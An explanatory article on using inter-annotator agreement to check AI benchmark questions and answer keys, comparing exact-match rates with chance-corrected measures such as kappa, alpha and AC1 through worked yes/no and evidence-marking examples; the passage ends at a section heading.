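# Inter-annotator agreement as a quality check on benchmark questions: exact-match rates and chance-corrected measures

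## How benchmark questions are reviewed and what an agreement figure records

Inter-annotator agreement is how closely people's labels match when they label the same material independently. The idea comes from content analysis, where trained coders sort texts into categories. Computational linguists adopted it in the mid-1990s to check hand-labelled text, and builders of AI benchmarks now use it too. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. Before releasing one, its builders usually have several people review the questions, then publish a number for how often the reviewers agreed, such as 90% or a kappa of 0.83. This number measures agreement between reviewers rather than the share of answers that are right, and it depends on who reviewed what, what they could see while reviewing, and when in the process someone counted the agreements.

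### Questions, answer keys and supporting evidence

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a test item as an individual question or problem in an evaluation. A benchmark question is a test item together with whatever the benchmark's builders store with it. For questions with set answers, they store an answer key, the answer that counts as correct, and a system earns the point when its answer matches the key. If the key is wrong, a system loses the point for answering correctly and earns it for giving the same wrong answer.

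Some benchmarks also store supporting evidence, meaning the sentences, passages or documents that justify the answer. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) takes 40 base questions from a public reading-comprehension set, one of which asks for the year of the Sichuan earthquake. The answer key is 2008, and the evidence is a passage that gives the year, with the relevant words marked. Deswal stores the evidence because a system scored only on its answer can look right even if it produces "2008" from memory or cites a passage about something else.

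*BioASQ Synergy* describes BioASQ, a yearly biomedical question-answering challenge in which trained experts write questions from their own field and supply the expected answers and the relevant documents and text snippets. *List-wise learning to rank biomedical question-answer pairs with deep ranking recursive autoencoders* uses BioASQ questions to test a ranking method and lists four question types: yes/no questions and those that ask for a single entity, a list or a short summary.

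Marking evidence takes longer than answering. Reviewers in *eTracer* (2026) saw an answer beside numbered source sentences. For each sentence of the answer, they clicked the source sentences that supported or contradicted it, which took five to eight minutes per item. Any source sentence they didn't click counted as irrelevant, so the record doesn't show whether a reviewer judged it irrelevant or overlooked it.

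### From draft to release

Builders usually write the questions, have them reviewed, compare the reviews, adjudicate disagreements, revise the questions and release them, often repeating the middle steps. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend such a loop in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. Reviewers label a batch and the managers evaluate it. If the batch falls short, the managers send it back for correction, retrain the reviewers or rewrite the guidelines. Adjudication comes after this loop and settles the disagreements that remain.

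*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes its review process in unusual detail. The benchmark has 100 multiple-choice questions about 71 videos, each with 26 options. One of the project's five members wrote each question, along with its options, key and explanation, and two others answered it without seeing the key. The team compared the three answers and flagged 22 questions, mostly because a reviewer had picked a different option or found the wording ambiguous. They eventually corrected seven keys, replaced one question and clarified the wording of 23 more without changing the answers. The corrected keys and clarified wording alone account for 30 questions, so at least eight of the questions they changed were not among the 22 flagged. The published agreement figure, 0.826 on a chance-corrected measure (one that discounts the matches expected by luck), comes from the first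 round of answers and so describes the questions before these changes.

In an independent review, each reviewer judges without seeing the answer key or another reviewer's judgement. In a verification review, the reviewer sees an existing judgement and accepts or corrects it. *OKBench* (2025), a benchmark built from news articles, combines both in one review form. Reviewers first guess the answers without the article, then read it and answer again. Finally, they see the stored answers and judge whether the article supports them exactly.

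The two kinds of review produce percentages that look alike. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), reviewers screened candidate questions, and part of that work was sorting the conflicts among the retrieved documents into five types. The second reviewer saw the first one's finished review and could approve, change or reject it. The two matched on the conflict type in 1,378 of 1,454 records, or 94.8%. In three batches, totaling 343 records, the second reviewers accepted every first review unchanged. Mishra and colleagues call the result "verification consistency", which is an accurate name because a batch without edits counts as perfect agreement whether the second reviewer reread every document or merely trusted the first reviewer. For their training data, two reviewers each saw a label proposed by a panel of language models, and they matched on the same five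 types in 83.5% of records. Because the records differ, the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure how seeing the first review affects the second, but the percentages still shouldn't be reported as the same measure.

Some designs are mixed. In *EgoSPARK* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions about first-person video, three reviewers could not see one another's decisions, but each started from labels already on the screen and accepted them, edited them or removed the question. Checking existing labels independently is a weaker test than labeling the questions from scratch.

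Adjudication settles disagreements between reviewers through discussion, a vote or a ruling by another reviewer. Klie and colleagues also include statistical models that give more weight to reviewers with a better record. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether systems can spot gaps in research proposals, a senior reviewer reads the item, both reviews and the source material, then assigns the final label. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a benchmark of memory in long conversations, three reviewers revise answers and evidence together until they reach consensus. Both projects compute agreement on the initial decisions, before adjudication. This is sound practice, because agreement measured after a discussion mostly shows that the reviewers have settled their differences. As a result, the published figure is based on the labels from before adjudication, while the released file contains the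 final ones.

Builders can also drop disputed questions. In *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Urdu, 17,565 questions entered review. The builders set aside questions that reviewers had flagged as damaged or felt unsure about, and those with only one review, which left 16,070. The reviewers gave the same answer on 14,459 of these, an agreement of 0.90, and the builders released only those. The released questions are 0.82 of all those that entered review.

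### Agreement with each other and agreement with the key

Agreement can be measured between two reviewers or between each reviewer and the answer key, and papers do not always separate the two. An and colleagues' figure of 0.826 counts the question writer's key as one of the three answers, so it combines both kinds of agreement.

*HABIT-Bench* (2026) reports agreement between reviewers separately from their agreement with the answer key. The benchmark tests whether an AI assistant can work out a user's habits from a long history and pick the fitting action out of four. Two reviewers chose an action for each sampled question, and a third settled their differences. None of the three saw the key until the record was frozen. On the 545 travel questions that both reviewers answered, they gave the same answer 92.8% of the time. One reviewer matched the key on 515 of 577 answers and the other on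 501 of 564, about 89% each.

Those counts imply that on at least five questions, both reviewers chose the same answer and the key held another. The second reviewer missed the key 63 times. At most 19 of those misses can lie outside the 545 shared questions, so at least 44 are among them. The reviewers differed on only 39 of the shared questions, so they must have agreed on at least five of the 44. On each of these questions, either both reviewers made the same mistake or the key was wrong, and both cases count as successes in the agreement rate.

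An agreement rate that counts only questions both reviewers answered can leave out defective questions. The review covered 340 finance questions, and the reviewers agreed on all 336 that both answered, so the reported agreement was 100%. The second reviewer left the other four blank because each request contained a requirement that none of the four options met. The first reviewer picked the keyed option anyway. The builders found and corrected these four questions through a separate quality checklist and the third reviewer's ruling.

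An agreement figure also covers only what the reviewers wrote down. Deswal's two reviewers judged whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. They agreed with each other on 99.4% of 160 items and, on average, with the hidden key on 99.7%. Their forms had no field for the exact words that support an answer, so the marked passages in the benchmark went largely unchecked, as Deswal acknowledges. Agreement can be much lower when reviewers are asked for such detail. The three reviewers in *EgoSPARK* reached the same verdict on 90.3% of 62 questions, but their records of which events in the video depended on which had an overlap of only 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

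### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements come out the same. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement is evidence for reliability. Artstein and Poesio argue in their survey of the field, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that if different people produce consistently similar labels, they have probably understood the guidelines in a similar way and will go on labelling that way. If they do not, some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. Reliability is thus a precondition for showing validity.

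Agreement between reviewers does not show that their answer is correct. Artstein and Poesio warn that two people who witness the same thing can have a prejudice in common and both be mistaken. Reviewers of benchmark questions may share a prejudice because they read the same guidelines, trained in the same field, or, as in An and colleagues' project, wrote other questions for the same set. Blind review stops reviewers from copying each other, but it does not correct a misreading they already share.

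Klie and colleagues accept that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. They explain that builders still rely on agreement as a proxy because nobody can observe validity directly. They also recommend inspecting a sample of the finished labels by hand, and they caution against reading low agreement as proof of bad labels, because some questions have no single right answer.

Even a fully correct answer key does not show that a benchmark measures the intended ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define the construct, the specific ability they want to measure, and then to justify that the test measures it. A set of science questions could have a correct key and still measure textbook recall when its builders wanted to measure reasoning, and reviewers who only answer the questions would have no reason to check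 for this.

### One hundred yes/no questions

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers independently answer the same 100 yes/no questions. Each question comes with a ten-sentence passage, and the reviewers mark the sentences that support their answer.

| | Reviewer B: yes | Reviewer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Reviewer A: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

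Exact-match agreement is the share of questions on which the reviewers gave identical judgements. For yes/no answers it is the same as percent agreement, which Artstein and Poesio call observed agreement. Each question scores 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ, and the agreement rate is the average of these scores, here (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90. Scott's 1955 definition, which they quote, requires the two people to work independently, so a rate from a verification review uses the same formula but doesn't meet the definition.

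The evidence gives a second comparison.

| | Identical sentences marked | Different sentences marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Different answers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

On six questions, the reviewers marked identical sentences but gave different answers, which can easily happen when two people read the same sentence in opposite ways. Joint exact match is the share of questions on which the reviewers gave the same answer and marked identical evidence, which is 54 / 100 = 0.54. Unlike measures that give credit for partial overlap, it counts a reviewer who marks sentences 3 and 4 as not matching one who marks 3, 4 and 7.

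Neither figure determines how many answers are correct. Suppose every question has a right answer. Since there are only two answers to choose from, exactly one reviewer is right on each of the ten disputed questions. On each of the other 90, both are right or both are wrong. The pair's average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95 with the same agreement of 0.90. We expect careful readers to score well above the bottom of that range because of what we know about careful readers, not because of the 0.90.

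The builders of this small benchmark now have two figures from one round of reviews, 0.90 and 0.54. Which measure should they report, and should they correct it for chance, given that both reviewers said yes nine times out of ten? How much does agreement between the reviewers show about whether the answer is correct? If the builders rewrite or drop the ten disputed questions, or all 46 that fail the joint test, until the reviewers agree, what changes in the benchmark besides the agreement figure?

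## Theory: correcting yes/no agreement for chance

Two reviewers who answered at random would still agree on many questions. If each said yes nine times out of ten, they would both say yes on about 81 of 100 questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no on about one (0.1 × 0.1), an agreement rate of 0.82. The reviewers in the hundred-question example also said yes nine times out of ten, and their agreement rate was 0.90. A chance-corrected measure shows how far that rate exceeds the agreement expected by chance. Statisticians disagree about how much agreement to expect by chance, and five well-known measures give values between 0.44 and 0.88 for the same hundred pairs of answers.

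### The common formula

Artstein and Poesio set out the reasoning behind most of these measures. Start with the observed agreement, here 0.90. Then choose a model of chance and work out the expected agreement, which is the share of questions on which reviewers would match if they behaved as the model describes. Subtracting the expected agreement from 1 gives the most agreement beyond chance that any pair could reach. The measure is the fraction of that maximum that this pair did reach:

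measure = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means exactly as much agreement as the chance model predicts, and a negative value means less than that. The observed agreement is the same for every measure, so the measures differ only in their expected agreement, which depends on each measure's assumption about how a guessing reviewer would answer.

### Five models of a guessing reviewer

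**S**, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, assumes that a guessing reviewer picks each available answer equally often. With two possible answers, two guessing reviewers would agree half the time, so expected agreement is 0.50 and S is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. With k possible answers, expected agreement is 1/k, which makes S sensitive to options that nobody uses. If the builders add "cannot tell" to the form and both reviewers ignore it, expected agreement drops to one third and S rises to 0.85, although no answer has changed. Scott objected to this in 1955, and *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) still gives it as one reason to reject S.

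**Scott's pi** assumes that reviewers who guess choose each answer in proportion to how common it is, and that these proportions are the same for every reviewer. Scott estimated them by pooling the reviewers' answers. The two reviewers in the example gave 200 answers, 180 of them yes, so the pooled share of yes is 0.9. Expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and pi is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

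**Cohen's kappa**, from 1960, allows the two reviewers to guess yes at different rates. Expected agreement is reviewer A's share of yes answers times reviewer B's, plus the same product for no. Both reviewers in the example said yes 90 times, so expected agreement is again 0.82 and kappa is also 0.44.

Kappa and pi differ only when one reviewer says yes more often than the other. If the reviewers still agree on 85 yes answers and 5 no answers, but A says yes and B says no in all ten disputes, then A says yes 95 times and B 85 times. The pooled share of yes answers is still 0.9, so pi stays at 0.44. Kappa's expected agreement falls to 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815, so kappa rises to 0.46 even though the disagreements have become more one-sided.

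Hayes and Krippendorff treat this as a disqualifying fault because a systematic difference between reviewers is a sign of unreliable data. Artstein and Poesio are less critical, and compare the reviewers to an optimistic and a pessimistic investment analyst. The two analysts will seldom agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists, and kappa is higher as a result. Artstein and Poesio still recommend pi or alpha for judging whether other people would reproduce the labels. Craggs and Wood, in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, also accept only measures that assume one common distribution of labels. In practice, the choice between pi and kappa rarely changes the figure by much.

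**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreements. For two reviewers and yes/no answers, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short formula that amounts to

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (yes answers × no answers)

where n is the total number of answers, two per question, and d is the number of questions on which the reviewers differ. The example gives 1 − (199 × 10) / (180 × 20) = 0.45. The guessing model behind it is like putting all 200 answers in a box and dealing them out again in random pairs. A dealt answer doesn't go back into the box, so its partner is very slightly less likely to match it, and expected agreement is 0.819 where pi has 0.820.

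That adjustment is the only difference between alpha and pi here. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, give the gap as (1 − pi) divided by twice the number of questions, which comes to 0.003 for the hundred questions. The gap matters only for tiny sets. In Krippendorff's ten-item illustration, two observers agree on six items, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a pi of 0.048.

Hayes and Krippendorff describe alpha for two observers as "asymptotically equal" to Scott's pi, meaning that the two converge as the data grow. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures for language data, mistakenly calls alpha "mathematically equivalent" to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything. Suppose reviewers A and B answer 100 questions. Both say yes to 30, both say no to 30, and A says yes and B says no to the other 40. Kappa is 0.31, while pi and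 alpha are both 0.20. Alpha approaches kappa only when both reviewers say yes at the same rate, because kappa and pi are then equal.

**AC1** uses different assumptions. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that reviewers give the answer if they know it and toss a fair coin if they don't. A match counts as chance only if at least one of the two reviewers tossed a coin, and half of such questions are expected to produce a match. Gwet can't observe the tosses, so he estimates the share of questions involving one from the answers. Because coin tosses would split evenly between yes and no, the formula assumes more guessing the closer the actual answers are to an even split. If p is the pooled share of yes answers, the estimated share of questions involving a guess is 4p(1 − p), and expected agreement is half of that, 2p(1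 − p). For the example, 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, expected agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's expected agreement never exceeds 0.5. For yes/no answers, pi's expected agreement is never below 0.5, and S's is always 0.5. So on any set of yes/no reviews, AC1 is at least as high as S, and S is at least as high as pi, which means a builder who wants a high figure can choose AC1 before collecting any data.

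With three or more reviewers, many papers report "Fleiss's kappa". Observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that match, so a question on which two of three reviewers said yes contributes one third. Fleiss calculated expected agreement from all reviewers' pooled answers, so the measure extends Scott's pi, despite its name. Artstein and Poesio trace much later confusion to the name.

### What skew does

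Skew is the degree to which one answer outnumbers the other. Changing only the mix of answers, while keeping the ten disputes, shows its effect. Both reviewers now say yes on 45 questions and no on 45, and each still says yes on five of the ten disputed questions. Exact-match agreement is still 0.90. The pooled share of yes answers is now one half, so the models of chance give practically the same expected agreement, 0.50.

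| Measure | How a guessing reviewer answers | 85 joint yes, 5 joint no | 45 joint yes, 45 joint no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | (no correction) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S | Fair coin | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scott's pi | At the pooled rate | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | At the reviewer's own rate | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | By drawing from the pooled answers | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | Fair coin, on some questions only | 0.88 | 0.80 |

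Kappa nearly doubles and AC1 falls between the two columns, although the reviewers disagreed equally often in both. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and it is now known as the kappa paradox.

It would be natural to suspect that the reviewers in the skewed case were simply less able. They need not be. Gwet works out kappa as a function of how accurate the reviewers are and how many true answers are yes. Suppose each of two reviewers is right 95% of the time, on true yes and true no questions alike, and that they make their mistakes independently. They match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the questions, whatever the mix of true answers. Kappa does depend on the mix. With a for accuracy and t for the share of questions whose true answer is yes,

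kappa = (2a − 1)² t(1 − t) / [(2a − 1)² t(1 − t) + (1 − observed)/2]

At t = 0.50 this is 0.2025 / (0.2025 + 0.0475) = 0.81. At t = 0.95 it is 0.0385 / (0.0385 + 0.0475), or about 0.45.

| True answers that are yes | Exact match | Kappa | AC1 | Share of a reviewer's "no" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
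| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The last column helps explain what the falling kappa reflects. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 questions have yes as the true answer. A reviewer with 95% accuracy wrongly says no to 95 of the 1,900 and rightly says no to 95 of the other 100, so half of the reviewer's no answers are wrong. The reviewer is as accurate as before, but a no answer is much less reliable because mistakes on the many yes questions now produce as many no answers as the true no questions do. This matters to anyone using those answers to build an answer key, but neither the exact-match rate nor AC1 shows it.

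Real reviewers may also be more accurate on one answer than the other. For example, it may be easier to confirm that a passage supports a claim than to notice that it doesn't. Gwet acknowledges that even the exact-match rate then changes with the mix of questions, although only slightly if the two accuracies are close.

### Agreement on yes and agreement on no

Builders can avoid choosing a model of guessing by reporting agreement separately for each answer. Agreement on no is the share of all no answers, from either reviewer, that the other reviewer matched. In the skewed example, A and B each said no ten times, which makes 20 no answers. They both said no on five questions, which accounts for 10 of the 20, so agreement on no is 10 / 20 = 0.50. Agreement on yes, calculated the same way, is 170 / 180 = 0.94.

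These two figures also account for the low kappa, since 0.94 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.44. For yes/no answers from two reviewers, the two figures' sum minus 1 always equals Scott's pi, and it also equals kappa when both reviewers say yes equally often. Artstein and Poesio similarly show that when one answer is rare and disputes are few, pi and kappa are close to the share of one reviewer's rare answers that the other reviewer repeats. A kappa of 0.44 in a skewed set therefore mostly reflects agreement on the no answers. The pair 0.94 and 0.50 gives the same information, and a reader can check it against the table by eye.

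Separate figures for yes and no are most useful when a reviewer gives the same answer to every question. Suppose A says yes to all 100 questions while B says yes to 90 and no to 10. They agree on 0.90 of the questions. Kappa's expected agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90, so kappa is 0, and it would be 0 for any number of no answers from B. A kappa of 0 makes sense because A's answers would have been the same with the questions hidden. Pi is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. Agreement on yes is 0.95 and agreement on no is 0.

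Alpha can be 0 even when two reviewers agree on almost every question. A textbook chapter, *Inter-Coder Agreement*, gives an example in which two coders agree on three of four cases but alpha is 0.000, because one coder never used one of the categories. With Krippendorff's formula, the same can happen in a set of any size. If two reviewers both answer yes to 99 questions and disagree on the hundredth, there is one no among 200 answers, and alpha is 1 − (199 × 1) / (199 × 1) = 0. One disagreement in a set of 10,000 questions would also give 0 if every other answer were yes.

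If both reviewers say yes to everything, observed agreement is 1 and so is the expected agreement for pi and kappa, so both measures become zero divided by zero. Alpha is also undefined, because the count of no answers in its denominator is zero. S and AC1 both equal 1. Software and authors handle the undefined cases differently, and a reader may not be able to tell which method a paper used. In a simulation, Gwet replaced an expected agreement of 1 with 0.99999, which turns every undefined kappa into 1. Reporting agreement separately for yes and no depends less on such conventions, because the report can give agreement on yes as 1.00 and state that there were no "no" answers to compare.

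### Why correct at all

According to Artstein and Poesio, Scott wanted to correct percent agreement for chance so that agreement figures could be compared. Percent agreement favours schemes with few categories, because two people labelling at random will match on half the items when there are two labels and on a third when there are three. It also tends to be higher when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of the items belong to one category, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of them. An observed agreement of 90% would then be worse than chance, though it would be far better than chance on an evenly divided set. On this view, if two datasets both report 0.90, readers learn very little about which one has the more dependable labels. Cohen proposed kappa to deal with the same problem.

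Hayes and Krippendorff go further, calling percent agreement "flawed in nearly all important respects". One flaw is that its zero has no useful meaning, because reviewers who work independently will almost never disagree on every question. Nobody can therefore say what a value 40% of the way up the scale represents. Hayes and Krippendorff want zero to mark the point at which the answers bear no statistical relation to the questions. On this view, expected agreement sets the zero point of the scale, and using it doesn't assume that the actual reviewers guessed.

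Artstein and Poesio defend the low chance-corrected values that skewed data produce, though they concede that the result looks strange. If 95% of items share one label and two coders label at random in those proportions, both will choose the correct label on about 86% of items, yet the chance-corrected value will be close to zero. They consider this the right outcome because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. A coder who applies the common label indiscriminately will also score high on agreement and accuracy, so only the rare label can show whether coders can tell the categories apart.

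When few questions receive the rarer label, kappa rests on little evidence, and a few answers can change it a lot. In the hundred-question example, suppose two of the ten disputed questions had ended with both reviewers saying no. Exact-match agreement would rise from 0.90 to 0.92 and kappa from 0.44 to 0.59. The same change in the evenly divided set would raise kappa only from 0.80 to 0.84. In Gwet's simulation of 100 cases, 95% of them positive, with two raters who each guessed on 5% of cases, the standard deviation between samples was about 0.16 for kappa and about 0.03 for AC1.

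Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff therefore advises sampling enough items to expect at least five chance agreements in each category. When one answer in ten is no, two reviewers would both answer no by chance on 1% of questions, so following this advice takes 500 questions. In the hundred-question example, only one such agreement is expected, so the kappa of 0.44 is a weak basis for judging the reviewers. A builder with a heavily skewed set would do better to review more questions than to look for a formula that gives a higher score.

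### Do careful reviewers guess?

The opposing camp starts from cases in which the corrected figure seems plainly wrong. Gwet gives one with two raters and 125 people.

| | Rater B: positive | Rater B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: positive | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: negative | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The raters agreed on 94.4% of the cases, but pi is −0.03, which would mean slightly less agreement than chance. Gwet calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the way pi and kappa calculate chance agreement. Both treat every rating as a possible guess. In the hundred-question example, 0.82 is the agreement expected if both reviewers guessed on all 100 questions, which trained reviewers are unlikely to do. If they guess on only a few hard questions, luck can account for only a few of their matches, and the formulas subtract far too much.

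Feng and Zhao make a related argument from the difficulty of the task. When a task is extremely hard, almost everyone has to guess and much of the agreement is luck. When it is extremely easy, almost everyone gets it right and the agreement is real. A sensible estimate of chance agreement should therefore increase with difficulty. They cite a controlled experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate decreased with difficulty while AC1's increased, and they conclude that alpha's "chance agreement" is really a measure of skew. For easy tasks, they add, plain percent agreement is better than its reputation. (Zhao and colleagues' experiment with judgements of bar lengths tests such claims against known answers.)

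Gwet's table is consistent with both camps' views. Seven people received a negative from one rater, and each time the other rater recorded a positive. Agreement is therefore 0.97 on positives and 0 on negatives. If all 125 people had the trait, the seven negatives were slips by two careful raters, so 94.4% fairly describes their work and a negative pi is absurd. But if some of the 125 lacked the trait, the raters never identified the same person as lacking it, and a value near zero fairly describes their ability to do so. The table doesn't show which of these is true, so finding out would require going back to the cases.

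### The 2016 exchange

The two camps argued directly in the journal *Methodology*. In a 2015 survey of how communication scholars measure reliability, Feng criticised alpha and defended AC1. Krippendorff answered in 2016 with "Misunderstanding reliability", and Feng and Zhao then replied, quoting or describing Krippendorff's objections.

Much of the disagreement is about what reliability means. Krippendorff defined it as "the ability to rely on data" that researchers generate to study something, so how difficult the coders found their task is irrelevant. Feng and Zhao found this definition arbitrary and noted that Krippendorff had earlier described alpha as a measure of agreement among observers. They care about the coders' ability to give consistent results, which depends heavily on difficulty. Each side's preferred measure follows fairly naturally from its definition. People who score AI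 systems on a benchmark are in the position Krippendorff describes, since they rely on the stored answers and have no particular interest in how hard the reviewers found the task. A builder deciding whether to keep or retrain a reviewer has more reason to listen to Feng and Zhao.

Krippendorff also held that data need enough variation for reliability to be estimated, and had earlier proposed a way to check whether a given set has enough. On this view, a low alpha when nearly every answer is yes reflects a lack of information about the reviewers, which would explain the paradox. Feng and Zhao respond that Feng had found the paradox even in data that pass Krippendorff's check. The worked figures above give their objection some support. The formula for two reviewers with 95% accuracy doesn't include sample size, so kappa stays at 0.45 however many questions they answer. More data will make the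 estimate steadier without moving it towards 0.81. Whether 0.45 is wrong depends on whether one wants to know the reviewers' accuracy, which hasn't changed, or how far to trust their no answers, which are less likely to be correct when nearly every true answer is yes.

Feng and Zhao make a smaller complaint that alpha's adjustment for sample size lowers it in larger samples, all else being equal. They describe this as "punishing larger samples and rewarding smaller samples". They are right about the effect, but with a hundred questions it is in the third decimal place.

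Krippendorff objected that AC1 isn't a chance-corrected measure except when expected agreement and expected disagreement are equal. Feng and Zhao answered by restating Gwet's derivation, in which 2p(1 − p) is the product of the probability of a lucky match given a guess and an estimate of how often guesses happen.

### Criticisms of AC1

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, develop Krippendorff's objection in detail. If two reviewers answer independently and each says yes with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also AC1's chance term. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with the disagreement expected from unrelated answers, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. In the hundred-question example, the expected agreement is 0.82 and the expected disagreement is 0.18. As a set becomes more skewed, the expected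 disagreement shrinks and AC1 subtracts less, even though unrelated reviewers would agree more often.

They illustrate the consequence with two raters who each say yes to 90% of the cases. These raters can disagree on at most 20% of the cases, which happens when they never say no to the same one. Agreement is then 0.80, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The two reviewers from the start of this section, who say yes 90% of the time without reading anything, would get an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.

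The model behind AC1 assumes that a guess is always a fair coin toss, so inattentive reviewers of this kind don't fit it. That assumption is weak for benchmark questions. A reviewer who has found that 45 of the first 50 questions were yes has good reason to answer yes when in doubt. Two reviewers who both do this will match on far more than half of their guesses, and AC1 will count most of those matches as real agreement.

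Gwet's main evidence for AC1 is that it comes closer than kappa to the true reliability. In the simulation with 95% positive cases, kappa fell short by 32% to 60%, and AC1 by at most 2.1%. Vach and Gerke reply that this is "in no way surprising", because Gwet defined the true reliability within the same coin-tossing framework that produced AC1. They are right about this. The simulation shows that AC1 works well if reviewers guess as Gwet assumes, but it can't show whether they do.

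Even on Gwet's assumptions, AC1 is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. If every disagreement involves a random guess, and guesses produce agreement as often as disagreement, there should be about as many chance agreements as disagreements. Ten disagreements in a hundred questions therefore imply about ten chance agreements and a true reliability of (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.89, whatever the skew. AC1 is close to this in the skewed set, at 0.88. In the evenly divided set it is only 0.80, because the formula then assumes a guess on all 100 questions, although ten disagreements imply guesses on only about 20. Gwet's analysis shows that the error is largest when the answers split evenly.

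AC1 has continued to spread despite these objections. Vach and Gerke count 3 citations of Gwet's paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They link part of its popularity to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which had Gwet as a co-author and compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. That study graded AC1 on a verbal scale designed for kappa, and many later authors did the same. Since AC1 is usually higher than kappa, the scale gives it more favorable grades. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that values of the two measures cannot be compared. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 might have a role of its own, with its own scale.

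Kappa and alpha remain the usual choices. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators (2024)* describes alpha as dominant in communication research and kappa as dominant in other fields, with complaints about both growing since 2013. Benchmark builders don't have to wait for statisticians to agree on a measure, because with two reviewers and yes/no questions, every measure discussed here can be calculated from four counts: both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement. A paper that reports "85, 5, 5, 5" lets readers calculate whichever measure they trust, and shows that the reviewers agreed on "no" only five times.

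## Theory: measuring agreement on supporting evidence

A yes/no question has two possible answers, but a reviewer marking evidence in a ten-sentence passage can choose any of 1,023 combinations of one or more sentences. If two reviewers chose at random, their answers to balanced yes/no questions would match half the time. Their evidence sets would match a tenth of the time if each reviewer picked one sentence out of ten, and once in 45 times if each picked two.

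Careful reviewers are also less likely to match exactly on evidence than on answers, because they can differ on every sentence. Suppose two reviewers make the same decision about each sentence 95% of the time, and their decisions are independent across sentences. The probability that they mark identical sets in a ten-sentence passage is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. This is the same rate as in the hundred-question example, where it looked poor beside the 0.90 for answers.

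### One rate for two judgements

The example's joint exact-match rate of 0.54 is the product of 0.90 agreement on the answers and 0.60 agreement on the evidence for questions where the answers matched. Swapping the two rates would also give 0.54. But if the questions were evenly divided between yes and no, 0.60 agreement on the answers would be only slightly above the 0.50 expected by chance, and the joint rate would not show this.

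Correcting the joint rate for chance doesn't separate the two judgements either. If chance means random picking, the answers score 0.80 (Bennett's S) and the evidence scores (0.60 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.59, assuming reviewers always mark two sentences. If chance is estimated from the reviewers' habits, as in Cohen's kappa, the answer score drops to 0.44, while the evidence score stays at 0.59 unless the reviewers tend to pick particular sentences. Which judgement scores lower therefore depends on the model of chance, and a builder can only see this by calculating the two figures separately.

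The four cells of the joint table are more useful than any single rate because they point to different repairs.

| Answer | Evidence | Questions | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Identical | 54 | Shared reading, right or wrong | A sample, against the key |
| Same | Different | 36 | Two sufficient passages, an extra sentence of context, or a right answer with the wrong support | Whether each set is enough by itself |
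| Different | Identical | 6 | One passage read two ways, or a slip in recording the answer | The wording of the question |
| Different | Different | 4 | Passages that conflict, or one that a reviewer missed | The whole passage |

A builder who treats all 46 failures alike might delete 36 questions whose answers nobody disputed. The six questions where reviewers chose identical evidence but gave opposite answers probably deserve attention first, because more time to search is unlikely to resolve those disagreements.

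In this example, the reviewers marked identical evidence equally often whether or not they agreed on the answer (54 of 90 and 6 of 10), so the two kinds of agreement are independent. In a real set they may well be related, and publishing the four counts would let readers see how strongly.

### Giving credit for partial overlap

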